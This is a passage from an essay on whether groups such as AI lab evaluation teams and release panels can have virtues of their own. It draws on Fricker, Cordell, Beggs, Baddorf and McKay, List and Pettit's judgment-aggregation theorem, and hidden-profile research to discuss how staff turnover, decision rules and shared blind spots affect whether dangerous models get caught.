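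Fricker's later work gives the institution itself something closer to a character. She calls it an ethos in a chapter on institutional vices that she dates to 2021. Kidd (2021), in *Epistemic Corruption and Political Institutions*, explains that an ethos consists of collective motives and values that direct what an institution does and that, like a person's character, must last over time and through changed circumstances. Joint commitments bind the ethos together, and Kidd counts people who comply because of incentives or social pressure as "going along". An institution has a vice when it culpably lapses in its collective motives or in how it carries them out.

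Kidd contrasts two government departments that both keep publishing inaccurate information about their own work. One has outdated systems and no clear reporting guidelines. The other is under a newly elected government that wants to hide embarrassing facts. Kidd counts both as having vices, but only the second has a bad motive. This distinction matters less to citizens who rely on the figures than to anyone who wants to fix the departments, because new software would help the first but might only help the second hide facts more efficiently.

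An ethos can also get worse while the written rules stay the same. Kidd lists several ways this happens. An institution may promote people who behave badly, mock or push out those who set a good example, or make good conduct so risky for the individual that few people are willing to act well. Warnings not to "rock the boat" are a typical sign of the last of these. A lab's testers might keep their formal right to object to a release but learn not to use it after seeing a colleague's career stall for objecting.

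A group whose membership keeps changing may struggle to keep an ethos that rests on joint commitments. Malone (2013), in *The Foundations of International Political Virtue*, built a model of collective character on Gilbert's theory and applied it to the British state. He concluded that the cabinet could have virtues and vices, but that the capacity for collective character shifted as governments changed. To find a lasting bearer of the state's character, he had to add a commitment of the population as a whole. A lab has no equivalent population, so it would have to rely on new employees accepting the existing commitments when they join and on colleagues continuing to enforce them.

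### Cordell's reply

Cordell (2017), in *Group Virtues*, accepts most of Fricker's examples but disputes what they prove. He points out that she uses "individual" to mean both the dramatics committee member at home, who would like the parking spaces back, and the same person at a meeting, working for the society's survival. Fricker shows that the committee's devotion does not reduce to what its members feel at home. Cordell agrees, and thinks nobody should have expected it to, because those feelings neither cause nor explain what members do at meetings. But the devotion may still reduce to what each person is committed to as a member.

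Fricker also argues that such commitments involve the group by nature, since nobody can be devoted as a committee member without a committee. Cordell replies that a relay runner cannot commit to passing the baton well unless relays, rules and teams exist, but the commitment is still hers, and each of her teammates has their own. He concludes that a commitment can belong to an individual even when it is about something thoroughly social.

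A defender of Fricker could add that the runners also commit to one another to compete as one team. Cordell grants this but applies Fricker's own requirement that virtuous conduct must happen because of the virtue. She used that requirement to deny that a jury is fair-minded if its prejudices merely cancel out. The night watch spots an intruder because each soldier on duty has taken on the aim of keeping watch together, and Cordell sees no additional trait of the watch that could explain what the soldiers do. He concludes that a group's virtue consists only in certain attitudes and motives that its members have as members.

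This is role-based individualism, although Cordell himself warns against theories of virtue that look only at individuals. He thinks institutions have valuable structures, and that these structures determine which attitudes a role calls for. He only denies that the structures are traits of character. (He makes a separate case against Donald Beggs, who locates group virtues in shared practices.)

Cordell also has a practical reason for distinguishing people from structures. If a group is accused of sexism, anyone who wants to end the sexism has to know which sexist rules have outlasted the people who made them, which members maintain those rules, who ignores the problem and who resists. He fears that judging the group as a whole would obscure these differences. Souhami's findings give him some support, because a general accusation against the police led managers to focus on the most visible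 target, the way their staff talked.

Gilbert's theory provides an answer to the first part of Cordell's argument. Gilbert writes that a joint commitment is "not a concatenation of personal commitments", and on this theory each member's commitments as a member derive from it. Similarly, a marriage involves only the two spouses, but one cannot first establish that each is a spouse and then add the results together to get a marriage. Cordell's argument is persuasive about constitution if relations among members count as facts about individuals. It is weaker as a claim about explanation, because what the team undertook together is part of why each scientist feels bound to repeat the experiment.

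### An evaluation team at work and at home

Suppose five people at an AI lab test new models for dangerous abilities. They sign contracts without reading them at home and forget to replace the smoke alarm battery, but at work they rerun every odd result. Anyone who skips a rerun has to explain it to the other four, and over several years they miss very little.

Fricker would call the team thorough because it has a joint commitment to thoroughness and lives up to it. Cordell would say that each of the five members is thorough in the role of tester, and that the team has no further thoroughness of its own. Both descriptions fit everything an inspector could see on an ordinary day.

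The two accounts differ slightly if one tester secretly loses interest. On Gilbert's view, he is still bound until the others release him, which explains why his fellow testers, and not only his manager, can rebuke him. Cordell can say that the role still obliges him and that his colleagues' own attitudes lead them to complain. On both accounts, the complaint protects the lab. If all five lost interest and kept quiet, the joint commitment would survive, as Ned and Olive's plan did, but nobody would rerun any tests.

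A different change to the example causes trouble for both sides. Suppose each of the five testers covers one kind of danger, as each soldier covers one direction, and the lab then builds a model with a dangerous ability that none of them covers. The testers are as thorough and as committed to one another as before, but the team misses the danger because of how it divided the work. Fricker can say that the team is no longer reliable and so has lost its virtue, while Cordell can say that the lab has a structural weakness but its testers' virtues are intact. Both replies are fair, but they imply that a lab's safety cannot be inferred from its members' attitudes, even the attitudes they have only at work.

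Role-based individualism also implies that vetting people outside their roles can miss traits that matter for safety. If the role brings out the testers' thoroughness, a lab that had judged all five by how they ran their households would have rejected them all. An individualist may answer that each tester was already disposed to be thorough if placed in such a team. That is true, but a recruiter cannot easily observe this disposition until the person joins such a team. And if most people would respond to the team in the same way, the disposition won't distinguish a safe lab from an unsafe one.

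### Whether character carries over between situations

How much vetting can reveal depends partly on how well people's behaviour in one setting predicts their behaviour in another, which psychologists have long disputed. In the 1920s Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave thousands of American schoolchildren opportunities to cheat, lie and steal, and found that a child's honesty in one setting only weakly predicted honesty in another. In *Personality and Assessment* (1968), Walter Mischel argued that measures of personality rarely correlated above about 0.3 with what people did in a particular situation. A correlation of 0.3 accounts for only 9 per cent of the variation in behaviour.

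In a 1973 experiment, John Darley and Daniel Batson sent theology students to another building to give a talk. On the way, each student passed a man slumped in a doorway. Of the students with time to spare, 63 per cent offered help, compared with 10 per cent of those who believed they were late. The philosopher John Doris concluded from research of this kind that few people have broad traits such as honesty or compassion, and that most have narrow ones tied to particular circumstances. Thoroughness on an evaluation team would be one such narrow trait.

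Defenders of broad traits reply that a single act is a poor measure of a person. In 1979 Seymour Epstein showed that behaviour becomes much more predictable when researchers average it over many days. William Fleeson (2001) had people record their behaviour several times a day, and found that each person varied widely from hour to hour while their averages stayed much the same from week to week. These results are strong evidence that people differ in stable ways. But an average describes how someone behaves across their usual mix of situations, and a lab needs to know how that person will behave in one unusual situation, such as the evening before a launch when a test has given a strange result.

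Some later experiments bear more directly on roles. *Business culture and dishonesty in the banking industry* (Cohn, Fehr and Maréchal 2014) describes an experiment in which employees of a large bank tossed a coin ten times in private and reported the results, with money for each winning toss. Employees who had first answered questions about their jobs reported wins 58 per cent of the time, compared with 52 per cent for those who had answered questions about everyday life. *Heterogeneity in banker culture and its influence on dishonesty* (Rahwan, Yoeli and Fasolo 2019) describes a similar experiment with bankers elsewhere, in which thinking about work did not make them significantly more dishonest. The effect of a professional role may depend on the culture of the particular workplace, or the original result may have been due to chance.

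Research on hiring suggests that both sides are partly right, since general character predicts job performance to some extent, but information closer to the role predicts it better. Sackett, Zhang, Berry and Lievens (2022) reanalysed decades of studies in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*. Conscientiousness correlated with job performance at about 0.19 overall, and at about 0.25 when the questionnaire asked specifically about behaviour at work. Structured interviews, which put the same job-related questions to every candidate, reached about 0.42. However, job performance is not the same as safety, since a manager may give a high rating to a tester who never delays a launch.

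Character outside the role may matter most for the people who start a team's commitments. Passengers can be thorough because their colleagues expect it, but in a new team, or one whose standards have slipped, nobody expects it. Somebody has to insist on the first rerun when no colleague demands it, so a lab hiring for that position has more reason to ask what the candidate does when nobody is checking.

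## Dispositions that belong to a group's practices

Once somebody has insisted on rerunning an odd result and colleagues have followed, such reruns may become the way the team works, and newcomers may pick up the habit without anyone openly committing to it. Several philosophers think that a group's character lies in lasting practices of this kind. Their accounts matter to a lab because a trait that rests on practices might remain when members leave.

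### Beggs's quilting group

Donald Beggs proposed in 2003 that some groups are moral agents with virtues of their own. According to Cordell, who rejects the proposal, Beggs requires such a group to have procedures or settled practices for making decisions, and to have solidarity, meaning that members take an interest in what happens to one another. Beggs calls a group with solidarity but no way of making decisions "blind", and a group with procedures but no solidarity "empty".

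According to Aristotle, people acquire virtues by repeating good actions until those actions become habits. Beggs thinks practices do for a group what habits do for a person. A practice, in his sense, is a shared pattern that many people follow in their actions, each in their own style. He compares these patterns to grammars, which people can follow without aiming to or being able to state the rules.

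Beggs's example is a quilting group of elderly middle-class women who regularly do charity work. Perhaps because celebrities have taken up the cause, they decide to raise money for people with AIDS in the inner city rather than help people like themselves, such as patients at an expensive hospice just outside town. It goes well, they do it again, and helping people quite unlike themselves becomes a normal part of what the group does. Beggs calls this the group's virtue of "radical tolerance". He adds that perhaps none of the women has acquired feelings that would lead her to act this way on her own.

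### Cordell's dilemma

Cordell starts from the common view that anyone with a virtue must be able to reflect on its value. A tolerant person can notice that she acted well and try to do so more often, even if she never thinks of the word "tolerance". In the quilting group, nobody does this, because Beggs wants the group's trait to be independent of anything the members think or feel about it, and a practice can't reflect on anything.

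Beggs could drop the requirement. The philosopher Julia Driver holds that a trait is a virtue if it tends to have good effects, whatever its owner's state of mind, and the quilters' practice might qualify because it makes society a little fairer. But Cordell replies that it then wouldn't matter whether the group is an agent. Outsiders or economic conditions could produce a useful practice in a group, and it would be just as useful if the group were not an agent. If the practice is valuable, somebody has reason to look after it, and the members are well placed to do so.

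This is a strong argument against crediting the quilters with a virtue in the full sense. It does not count against the more modest claim that the group has a lasting tendency none of its members has, which Cordell accepts is possible. The modest claim is the important one for a lab's safety. But he is right that somebody should look after the practice. If the quilters never notice whom they are helping, a new treasurer with a friend at the hospice could end the practice without anyone objecting. Likewise, testers who rerun odd results only out of custom might stop when reruns become expensive.

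### Virtue without a group mind

Baddorf and McKay try to show that an organisation can have a virtue without having a mind. Their theory, imitationism, covers organised groups that can survive the departure of at least some members. On this theory, such a group has a virtue if it has a disposition that resembles an individual virtue closely enough. The disposition must be reasonably stable, appear across a suitable range of situations, and do the same job as the individual virtue. Bravery, for instance, helps a person work out what to do in danger and then do it, and an organisation may have arrangements that help it do the same.

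The disposition must also resemble the virtue in content, meaning that it is about the same things. Courage involves an attitude towards danger, and compassion involves concern for other people. Baddorf and McKay doubt that organisations have beliefs or desires, but point out that a written sentence is about something even though it has no mind. A government's official position on immigration can have the same content as a person's beliefs about it. By the same reasoning, a lab's release policy can be about the danger that a model will help someone build a weapon.

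Some philosophers hold that all such content depends on consciousness, which organisations lack. Baddorf and McKay reply that most of these philosophers still allow unconscious things, such as sentences, to have second-hand content, and that a group's content could also be second-hand. They admit they have no theory of how this works.

Baddorf and McKay's main example is a company called ACME, borrowed from the philosopher Kendy Hess. Everyone at ACME cares about the environment. When the company plans a new production line for steel additives, one employee asks departments for proposals, another picks one and trims its cost, and five more adjust it in turn for reasons such as efficiency, worker safety and the supply of chemicals. Each change is sensible, but together they produce a line that pollutes a river. Baddorf and McKay call ACME careless because its decision process doesn't account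 for environmental effects that aren't obvious. One might object that the pollution was bad luck, since the river would have stayed clean if the last employee had left the plan alone. They reply that careless drivers don't crash on most trips either, and that many of their crashes wouldn't have happened on a different road.

They also imagine the reverse, a company whose employees are indifferent to the environment but carefully follow a policy of finding and correcting environmental problems. They count this company as virtuous, although its employees have never jointly committed to caring for the environment. But people who follow a policy carefully are at least conscientious about their work. The example therefore shows that a company can have a trait its employees lack, but not that it can do without any good dispositions among them.

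Imitationism also changes how we should assess juries whose prejudices cancel out. If a legal system reliably selects jurors with opposing biases, their fair verdicts are not accidental, and Baddorf and McKay attribute them to a collective virtue. They suspect that this virtue may belong to the legal system rather than to the jury, since a jury with different members might be a different jury. That seems right, because each jury disbands after its trial and only the selection method lasts.

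### Why call it a virtue?

Cordell would describe all this as good or bad structure. Baddorf and McKay think that would leave something out, because people admire some organisations and disdain others, such as a charity that keeps drifting from its mission, and these attitudes make more sense towards a character than towards a useful feature. They also expect members to care more about a vice in their organisation than about a feature with equally bad effects. They think the idea of character helps with design too, because a research group can start from the trait it wants, such as thoroughness, and then look for rules and people that would together produce it.

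On the demand for reflection, they place traits on a scale from the sharpness of a knife to fully human virtue, with organisations well towards the human end. They also suggest that some members could reflect on the organisation's behalf, while colleagues, bylaws and computer systems supply the rest of the virtue. Cordell also wants members to do the reflecting, and differs from them mainly over whether the result belongs to the organisation.

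### The same trait in different people

*Collective Virtue* argues more directly that a group's trait is something over and above its members' traits. A cautious research team can replace a member and remain cautious. Suppose the team declines to announce a discovery that its evidence doesn't support. A good explanation of this decision should cite something without which it would not have happened. If the team had not been cautious, it might well have announced the discovery, but with different members it would still have been cautious and declined. So the team's caution explains the decision better than the traits of its particular members do.

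The argument resembles List and Spiekermann's case for group-level explanation. Its weak point is that Byerly and Byerly assume whoever joined the team would be cautious or become so, which is what an individualist would want them to explain. A team that had hired a reckless scientist might have made the announcement.

Another of their arguments is based on belief and action. Calling the team cautious partly means that it tends to believe the weaker of two claims when both explain the data equally well. If Gilbert is right that a group's beliefs depend on what people believe as members, this tendency must depend on that too. But this shows only that members have certain dispositions as members, which role-based individualism already accepts.

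Byerly and Byerly define a collective virtue as a disposition to behave in the ways characteristic of that virtue, which a group can have to a greater or lesser degree. Unlike Fricker, they don't require reliable success. A fragile glass is still fragile even if it survives for years because a magician casts a protective spell whenever it falls. Similarly, a careless lab could have a spotless record if outside testers caught all its mistakes. For readers who distrust talk of group dispositions, Byerly and Byerly offer a second definition, in terms of how members are disposed to behave as members, and Cordell could accept most of it.

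They also describe virtues that only groups can have, because they concern how members treat one another. One is self-regulation, a group's tendency to hold its members to its standards. A team with this virtue can pass its other traits on to newcomers.

### Turning commitments into procedures

Fricker requires a virtuous group to be reliable but doesn't explain how it becomes so. Kaeslin (2024), in *Virtuous Collective Attention*, looks for the answer in Aristotle's distinction between virtue and self-control. A self-controlled person eats healthy food while longing for sweets, whereas a virtuous person has come to want the healthy food and is therefore more dependable. People become virtuous by training their feelings. A group has no feelings to train, so Kaeslin argues that it must put its commitments into policies, rules and procedures that keep it acting on them when its members are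 unmotivated.

One of Kaeslin's examples is a group that studies misleading concepts, such as "flirting" when people use the word for sexual harassment. Without rules, a complaint gets followed up only if someone feels like doing it that week. The group becomes dependable once it has a rule that somebody must respond within a week, and a stand-in for anyone who doesn't. The commitment then belongs to the roles, which different people can fill. Kaeslin does not claim that procedures guarantee good conduct or virtue, since a group can build a bad commitment into its rules just as firmly.

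Kaeslin's stronger claim is that no group can be virtuous without institutions of this kind. A possible counterexample is a group of friends who have cleaned their neighbourhood's streets every week for twenty years without any rules. She answers that they will need rules once strangers replace some of the friends, unless they expect every new member to become a friend, in which case friendship is their institution. This answer makes the claim harder to refute but less informative, because if an unwritten expectation of friendship counts as an institution, so will almost anything that keeps a group steady.

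De Rooij has a different reason for looking beyond joint commitment. In his example, the executives of a tobacco company have misled the public for decades. When their reputation starts to hurt profits, they jointly commit the company to honesty for its own sake, though each privately agrees only for the money. If the company keeps this commitment, Fricker's account seems to imply that it becomes honest at once, and that the executives could end its honesty just as quickly by agreeing to drop the commitment. De Rooij thinks a virtue should be harder to gain and to lose. He suggests that organisations can protect their values with legally binding charters or independent oversight boards. He also suggests that they acquire something like habits through routines, which are patterns of work that people repeat and adjust from experience. A routine developed over years can earn praise that a new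 resolution can't, because it reflects what the organisation has learned.

A good testing rule can prevent harm on its first day, but a routine's age is still useful evidence that people will follow it under pressure. If a routine is old, people have probably kept following it through some busy weeks and under impatient managers.

### Start-ups where nobody sees the whole product

Innocenti (2025), in *Reflexivity and AI start-ups*, applies imitationism to small AI companies, where people may work so fast and on such narrow tasks that nobody has an overall picture of the product. He asks whether the team could still reflect on what it is making. His model is the way honeybees choose a nest. A scout that finds a promising site dances to show other bees where the site is, and dances for longer if the site is better. The others inspect the site themselves and dance for it only if they also find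 it good.

In the start-up, a developer might notice that the most efficient way to do her task conflicts with her responsibilities outside the job. She tells her colleagues, who each consider the problem from their own position and either propose a technical solution or pass the concern on. This requires people who can step back from the efficient solution, who keep their wider responsibilities in mind, and who speak up. Innocenti calls the result "swarm moral reflexivity" and attributes it to the team because no member needs to think about the product as a whole.

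ACME is an awkward case for this proposal because its employees could do all of this and still pollute the river. Innocenti replies that nobody at ACME deals with the company's discharges in their daily work, so the division of tasks has left a gap. That is fair, but noticing the gap would require an overall view, and the proposal was meant for companies where nobody has one. The argument is also purely theoretical, with no evidence from actual start-ups. Finally, the proposal depends a good deal on individual character, because concerns will stop spreading if new developers don't speak up, however well the team handled them before.

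### A team whose members all leave

Suppose that one of the five testers described earlier, who are careless at home but rerun every odd result at work, leaves and is replaced about every seven months. After three years, none of the original five remains. Such turnover is normal in some hazardous work, for instance on aircraft carriers. If the team still reruns every odd result and still misses very little, its practice has persisted even though all its members have changed.

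When new testers replace the old ones, Beggs would say that the practice survives, including the custom that anyone who skips a rerun must explain why. Kaeslin would point to the five roles and the policies attached to them, and de Rooij to a routine that each newcomer has repeated and perhaps improved. For Byerly and Byerly, the team's own thoroughness survives in different people. Baddorf and McKay would also attribute a disposition to the team, but they would want to know how broad it is. If the new testers rerun odd results on the tests they inherited but never recheck results from a new kind of test, the team has kept a habit but lost most of its thoroughness.

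For Cordell, five people used to be thorough as testers, five others are now, and the same structure brought it out in all ten.

A stricter individualist would point to selection and training. Perhaps the hiring manager chose people who were already thorough, or perhaps each newcomer learned from a colleague who had learned from one of the original five. Families hand down recipes in this way, and nobody supposes that the family can cook over and above its cooks. This may well be the right explanation, but hiring, training by colleagues and written procedures would lead to different results if the lab changed the team in other ways:

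| What keeps the team thorough | An average tester joins | All five leave at once |
|---|---|---|
| The manager hires thorough people | She stays average | The team recovers if the same manager hires again |
| Colleagues teach and expect reruns | She becomes thorough | The team loses its thoroughness |
| Written procedures require reruns | She reruns odd results because she has to | Much of the thoroughness survives |

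Real teams usually combine selection, training by colleagues and written procedures. Selection fits the individualist view best, because one manager's good judgement is then the trait that lasts, and the lab should worry about that manager leaving. Training by colleagues is harder to classify. Each step is one person teaching another, but the newcomers' characters before they joined don't explain the outcome, and the team stays thorough only because its members leave one at a time. With written procedures, people still have to follow the rules, but they may do so without much thought.

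Turnover also limits what one can learn by assessing the people. In the first year, complete files on the five testers would have been little help in predicting how thorough the team would be in the fourth, because all five would be gone. Information about hiring, training and procedures would have been more useful. But the files on the current testers could matter a great deal for a release next week.

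### The word and the thing

Cordell could agree with Baddorf and McKay on every fact about this team and still disagree with them about whether it has a virtue. Their dispute is then largely verbal, and an assessor of organisational safety need not settle it, because a reliable tendency to catch dangerous models protects people whether or not it is called a virtue. The choice of word may still affect how employees behave. Baddorf and McKay cite research suggesting that employees identify more strongly with an employer they consider virtuous. This could encourage them to keep up good practices, but it could also make them slower to suspect that something is wrong.

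In practice, the dispute is about whether there is anything to assess besides the lab's current members. Cordell agrees with the collectivists that there is, since he recommends studying which features a group should have, which attitudes its members should have, and how these affect each other. Only an individualist who thinks a group's safety depends almost entirely on whom it selects would disagree. A lab could test that view with its own records by comparing how recruits worked before and after they joined the team, and by checking whether the team missed more problems when several members left together.

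## How decision procedures change what the same people decide

One way to find out whether a trait depends on particular people is to replace a team's members one by one. Another is to keep the people and change the decision procedure, the rule that turns their judgements into the organisation's decision. The procedure includes who votes, who can veto and in what order. In the earlier example, two labs had identical reviewers, and the outcome depended on how each lab treated one reviewer's silence. The procedure can matter just as much when every reviewer has finished testing and votes honestly.

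### A split panel

Suppose a lab may release a model only if its dangerous capabilities are below a set threshold (call this *p*) and its safeguards hold (*q*). Three reviewers study the same evidence and reach these judgements:

| Reviewer | Capabilities below threshold (*p*)? | Safeguards hold (*q*)? | Release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | No |
| C | No | Yes | No |
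| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the panel votes on each condition separately, and both must pass for release, it releases the model, because each condition passes by two votes to one. If the panel votes directly on release, it holds the model back by two votes to one. It also holds the model back if any single reviewer can veto a release. The reviewers' judgements are the same in all three cases, and each reviewer's answers are consistent.

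The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager described the same pattern in courts, where it became known as the doctrinal paradox. In one of their examples, three judges must find a defendant liable if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it. A majority accepts each point, but only one judge accepts both. The same problem can arise in any group that reasons from several connected judgements, and the philosopher Philip Pettit calls this general form the discursive dilemma.

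*Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) gives a more extreme example. Three employees who own their company are deciding whether to give up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They agree to buy it only if the danger is serious, the guard would work and they can bear the loss of pay. Each employee rejects a different condition, so all three oppose the purchase, but two of the three accept each condition. If they vote on each condition separately, they will buy a guard that none of them thinks they should buy. A release panel that votes this way on three conditions could likewise release a model against the judgement of every reviewer.

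Voting directly on release avoids this result, but the panel then holds back the model even though most reviewers think its capabilities are acceptable and most think its safeguards are too. Engineers who ask what to fix will get no clear answer. The panel could declare that one of the conditions has failed, but it would have no basis in the votes for choosing which one.

### List and Pettit's theorem

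One might hope that a cleverer voting rule would solve the problem. List and Pettit proved that none can, given some fairly natural demands. They consider rules that take each member's yes-or-no judgements on a set of connected statements and produce judgements for the group. They want the group to take a position on every statement, never to accept both a statement and its denial, and to accept whatever follows from what it already accepts. They also want the rule to meet three conditions:

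- *Universal domain*: the rule works for every possible combination of members' judgements, as long as each member is rational in the same three ways.
- *Anonymity*: the rule treats members equally, so the result stays the same if two members swap all their judgements.
- *Systematicity*: the group's judgement on a statement depends only on what members think of that statement, and it does so in the same way for every statement.

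The theorem is that no rule can do all of this if two or more people judge two independent statements and whether both are true.

The split panel proves it for three people. A and B accept *p*, A and C accept *q*, and B and C accept that *p* and *q* are not both true. Each of these three statements has two supporters, so anonymity and systematicity require the panel to accept all of them or none. If it accepts all of them, it contradicts itself. If it accepts none, it has rejected the statement that *p* and *q* are not both true, so it must accept that both are true, including *p*, which it has also rejected. The argument does not depend on majority voting, so it also rules out special majorities and any other rule based only on the number of supporters.

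### What a group can give up

Groups do reach decisions, so they must give up at least one of these demands. They could try to narrow the range of disagreement, which relaxes universal domain. Majority voting gives consistent results for an odd number of members if they can stand in a line so that, for every statement, those who accept it are all to one side of those who reject it. The majority then agrees with the middle person on every statement. Discussion may sometimes produce such a line, but none exists for the split panel, because A, B and C would each have to stand at an end.

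A lab could instead let one executive decide, which violates anonymity, or vote on the conditions and let those votes determine whether to release the model, which violates systematicity. List and Pettit find the second approach promising when people agree on which questions come first. But reviewers may not agree on this. One might decide about release by checking the two conditions, while another is so sure the model is dangerous that she concludes the safeguard tests must be faulty.

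The remaining practical option is to let the panel take no position on some statements. If a group votes on *k* statements and accepts only those supported by more than (*k* − 1)/*k* of its members, it will never contradict itself. The split panel judges three statements (*p*, *q* and whether both are true), so accepting one takes more than two-thirds of the panel, which means all three reviewers. They disagree about every statement, so the panel reaches no judgement. The lab then needs a default, which determines whether it releases the model or waits.

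### Is the panel an agent?

In *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, Pettit (2003) argues that any group that pursues purposes will face the dilemma and have to impose reason on its collective judgements. The problem can build up over time, even if members never vote on connected questions on the same day. List and Pettit imagine a political party that promises lower taxes in January and more defence spending in June. In September it must decide whether to cut other spending. Even if most members oppose the cuts, the party must either accept them or break an earlier promise. Pettit thinks that groups that impose reason on their judgements in this way are agents with minds of their own.

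In *Group agency and supervenience*, List and Pettit accept that a group's judgements supervene on what its members contribute. But they argue that a rational group's judgement on a statement can't in general depend only on its members' judgements on that same statement. So one can't learn whether the split panel officially favours release just by asking each reviewer about release.

But one could learn it by also asking the reviewers about both conditions and then reading the rule. *How to Be a Redundant Realist* (2012) objects that List and Pettit's conclusion doesn't follow from their premises. A group may hold beliefs that few of its members share, and these may depend on what members think about other questions, but they may still be predictable from facts about the members. In *Accounting for groups*, Alexander and Morley (2021) also doubt that the theorem's conditions describe how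 real groups form judgements.

The objection is persuasive against inferring group minds from voting rules. But it doesn't affect the more modest point that the verdict depends on both the judgements and the rule, which is all an assessor of a lab needs. Someone who knows everything about what A, B and C think, but not which voting rule their panel uses, cannot say whether the model will be released.

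### How much difference a rule makes

The split panel might be a rare case, so we also need to estimate how much the rule matters on average. Suppose each of three reviewers judges each condition correctly nine times out of ten, with all errors independent. The table compares safe models, which meet both conditions, with dangerous models, which fail one.

| Rule | Safe models released | Dangerous models released |
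|---|---|---|
| Majority vote on each condition | 94.5% | 2.7% |
| Majority vote on release | 90.5% | 2.3% |
| Release unless any reviewer objects | 53.1% | 0.07% |

For instance, a reviewer favours releasing a dangerous model only if they wrongly pass the condition it failed and rightly pass the other, which has a probability of 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. Under the veto rule, the model is released only if all three reviewers do this, so the probability of release falls to 0.09³, or about 0.0007.

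Philosophers have paid most attention to the choice between voting on the conditions and voting on release, but it makes only a modest difference here. Voting on release is never less cautious, because a majority that accepts both conditions also accepts each of them. The veto matters far more, cutting the number of dangerous releases to about a thirtieth of what a majority vote on release would allow, but it also blocks nearly half of the safe models. A lab under commercial pressure may not tolerate that for long, and might look for reviewers who object less often.

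### A shared blind spot

Suppose three reviewers at a lab check a model in turn, and any of them can stop it. If each misses 10 per cent of flaws and their misses are independent, the share of flaws that gets past all three is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1 per cent. However, reviewers' mistakes are often not independent.

Now suppose that all three reviewers are blind to the same 5 per cent of flaws, perhaps because they all learned to test models in the same way. Each reviewer still misses 10 per cent overall, so each must miss about 5.3 per cent of the remaining flaws. Even if those other misses are independent, the share of flaws that get past all three rises from one in a thousand to about 50 in a thousand, although each reviewer is as good as before.

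Adding a fourth reviewer with the same blind spot would hardly help. Replacing one of the three with someone who misses 20 per cent of flaws of every kind would help a great deal, even though she would be only half as reliable by the usual measure and would rank last on her individual record. She would catch four-fifths of the flaws that her colleagues cannot see, so the share of flaws that pass review would fall from 5 per cent to about 1 per cent.

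An individualist can answer that a blind spot is still a fact about each reviewer, and that files recording which flaws each person misses, as well as how many, would reveal the overlap. This is right, and the example therefore differs as evidence from the split panel, where even complete files would leave out the rule. But an assessor would have to compare the files to see the overlap. Procedures also affect how far the blind spots overlap. If the second reviewer reads the first one's favourable report before starting, or if all three run the same set of tests, people with quite different talents may miss the same things.

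### When groups fail to share what they know

The panel examples treat each person's judgement as fixed, but people on real panels talk before they vote. Discussion should help most when each person knows something the others don't. *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (Stasser and Titus, 1985) tested whether it does.

Stasser and Titus asked 228 American students, in groups of four, to choose among three imaginary candidates for student president. Candidate A was the best, with eight good points and four bad ones, while B and C each had four good and four bad. Some groups received all the information. In the others, each member saw all four of A's bad points but only two of the eight good ones, and the descriptions made one or both of the rivals look better than they were. Between them, the four members still had all the information. Psychologists call this arrangement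 a hidden profile, because no member can identify the best option alone. Stasser and Titus warned all the students that others in their group might know things they didn't.

Of the 18 groups in which everyone had all the information, 83 per cent chose A, compared with 18 per cent of the 38 groups with divided information. In groups where the descriptions favoured B, discussion raised support for B, the worse option, from 61 to 75 per cent of members. All seven groups that chose A despite divided information included at least two people who preferred A before the discussion.

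Stasser and Titus explain this partly by chance. A fact that four people know is more likely to be mentioned than one that only a single person knows. People also tend to argue for what they already favour. At a lab, four testers might all have seen the same reassuring results, while each has also seen a different alarming one. They could easily spend a meeting on the results they have in common and approve a model that all four would have held back if they had pooled their notes.

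A 2012 meta-analysis by Lu, Yuan and McLeod confirmed the basic finding. Across 65 studies of hidden profiles, groups whose information was divided among members were eight times less likely to reach the best decision than groups whose members all had the full information (reported in *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*). Low stakes are probably not the whole explanation. In an experiment described in *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making*, members had the same goals and could earn money by choosing well, but groups still usually chose the inferior option.

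Some of the causes lie in how individuals think. Nicholson, Hopthrow and colleagues (2021), in *‘I’ve Just Been Pretending I Can See This Stuff!’*, cite a calculation that almost half of groups would fail even if members exchanged every fact, because people give too much weight to information that supports their first preference. *Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks* suggests that people also fail to allow for repetition, so an argument seems stronger when they hear it again. An individualist could fairly conclude that groups of less biased people would do better.

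However, the procedure can greatly change what people with ordinary biases decide. Nicholson and colleagues describe an experiment by Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt in which some groups had to exchange facts about the options before anyone stated a preference. Of these groups, 40 per cent found the best option, compared with 7 per cent of groups that started with preferences. Changing the order of a meeting takes almost no effort, though most groups that exchanged facts first still didn't find the best option.

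A group's norms and its members' initial opinions affect its decisions too. Nicholson and colleagues also report that groups with a norm of critical thinking outperformed groups with a norm of consensus. In *Group decision making in hidden profile situations*, Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues found that, among 135 groups of three, those whose members disagreed at the start solved hidden profiles more often, even if no member had favoured the right answer. Staged disagreement is less dependable. In one study, telling each member to argue for a different candidate brought out more information but did not improve decisions. In another, *Uncovering hidden profiles*, groups with a devil's advocate made better decisions but had more personal conflict, which could make it harder to carry out those decisions.

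### Collective intelligence

If groups of similar people can perform so differently, perhaps groups have something like a general ability of their own. Psychologists infer that individuals have general intelligence because people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups* (Woolley, Chabris and colleagues, 2010) looked for the same pattern in 192 groups with 699 members in total.

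In their first study, 40 groups of three spent up to five hours on tasks such as visual puzzles, brainstorming and negotiating over limited resources. A group that did well on one task tended to do well on the rest, and a single statistical factor, which they called *c*, accounted for 43 per cent of the variation in scores. A group's *c* score predicted how well it then played checkers against a computer, with a correlation of 0.52. The correlation between its members' average intelligence and its checkers performance was 0.18, which was not statistically significant.

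A second study, of 152 groups, gave similar results with an architectural design task as the final test. Individual intelligence predicted how well people did on this task when they worked alone, but a group's average intelligence did not significantly predict how well the group did. Across both studies, the correlation between members' average intelligence and *c* was only 0.15. Groups scored higher on *c* when their members were good at reading emotions from photographs of eyes, and lower when a few people did most of the talking.

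These correlates do not all support the same side of the debate. People keep their skill at reading emotions when they move between groups, so a lab could select for it, as an individualist would recommend. Equal turn-taking is harder to assign to either side because it depends on how people behave together, and someone who talks too much in one group may be quiet in another.

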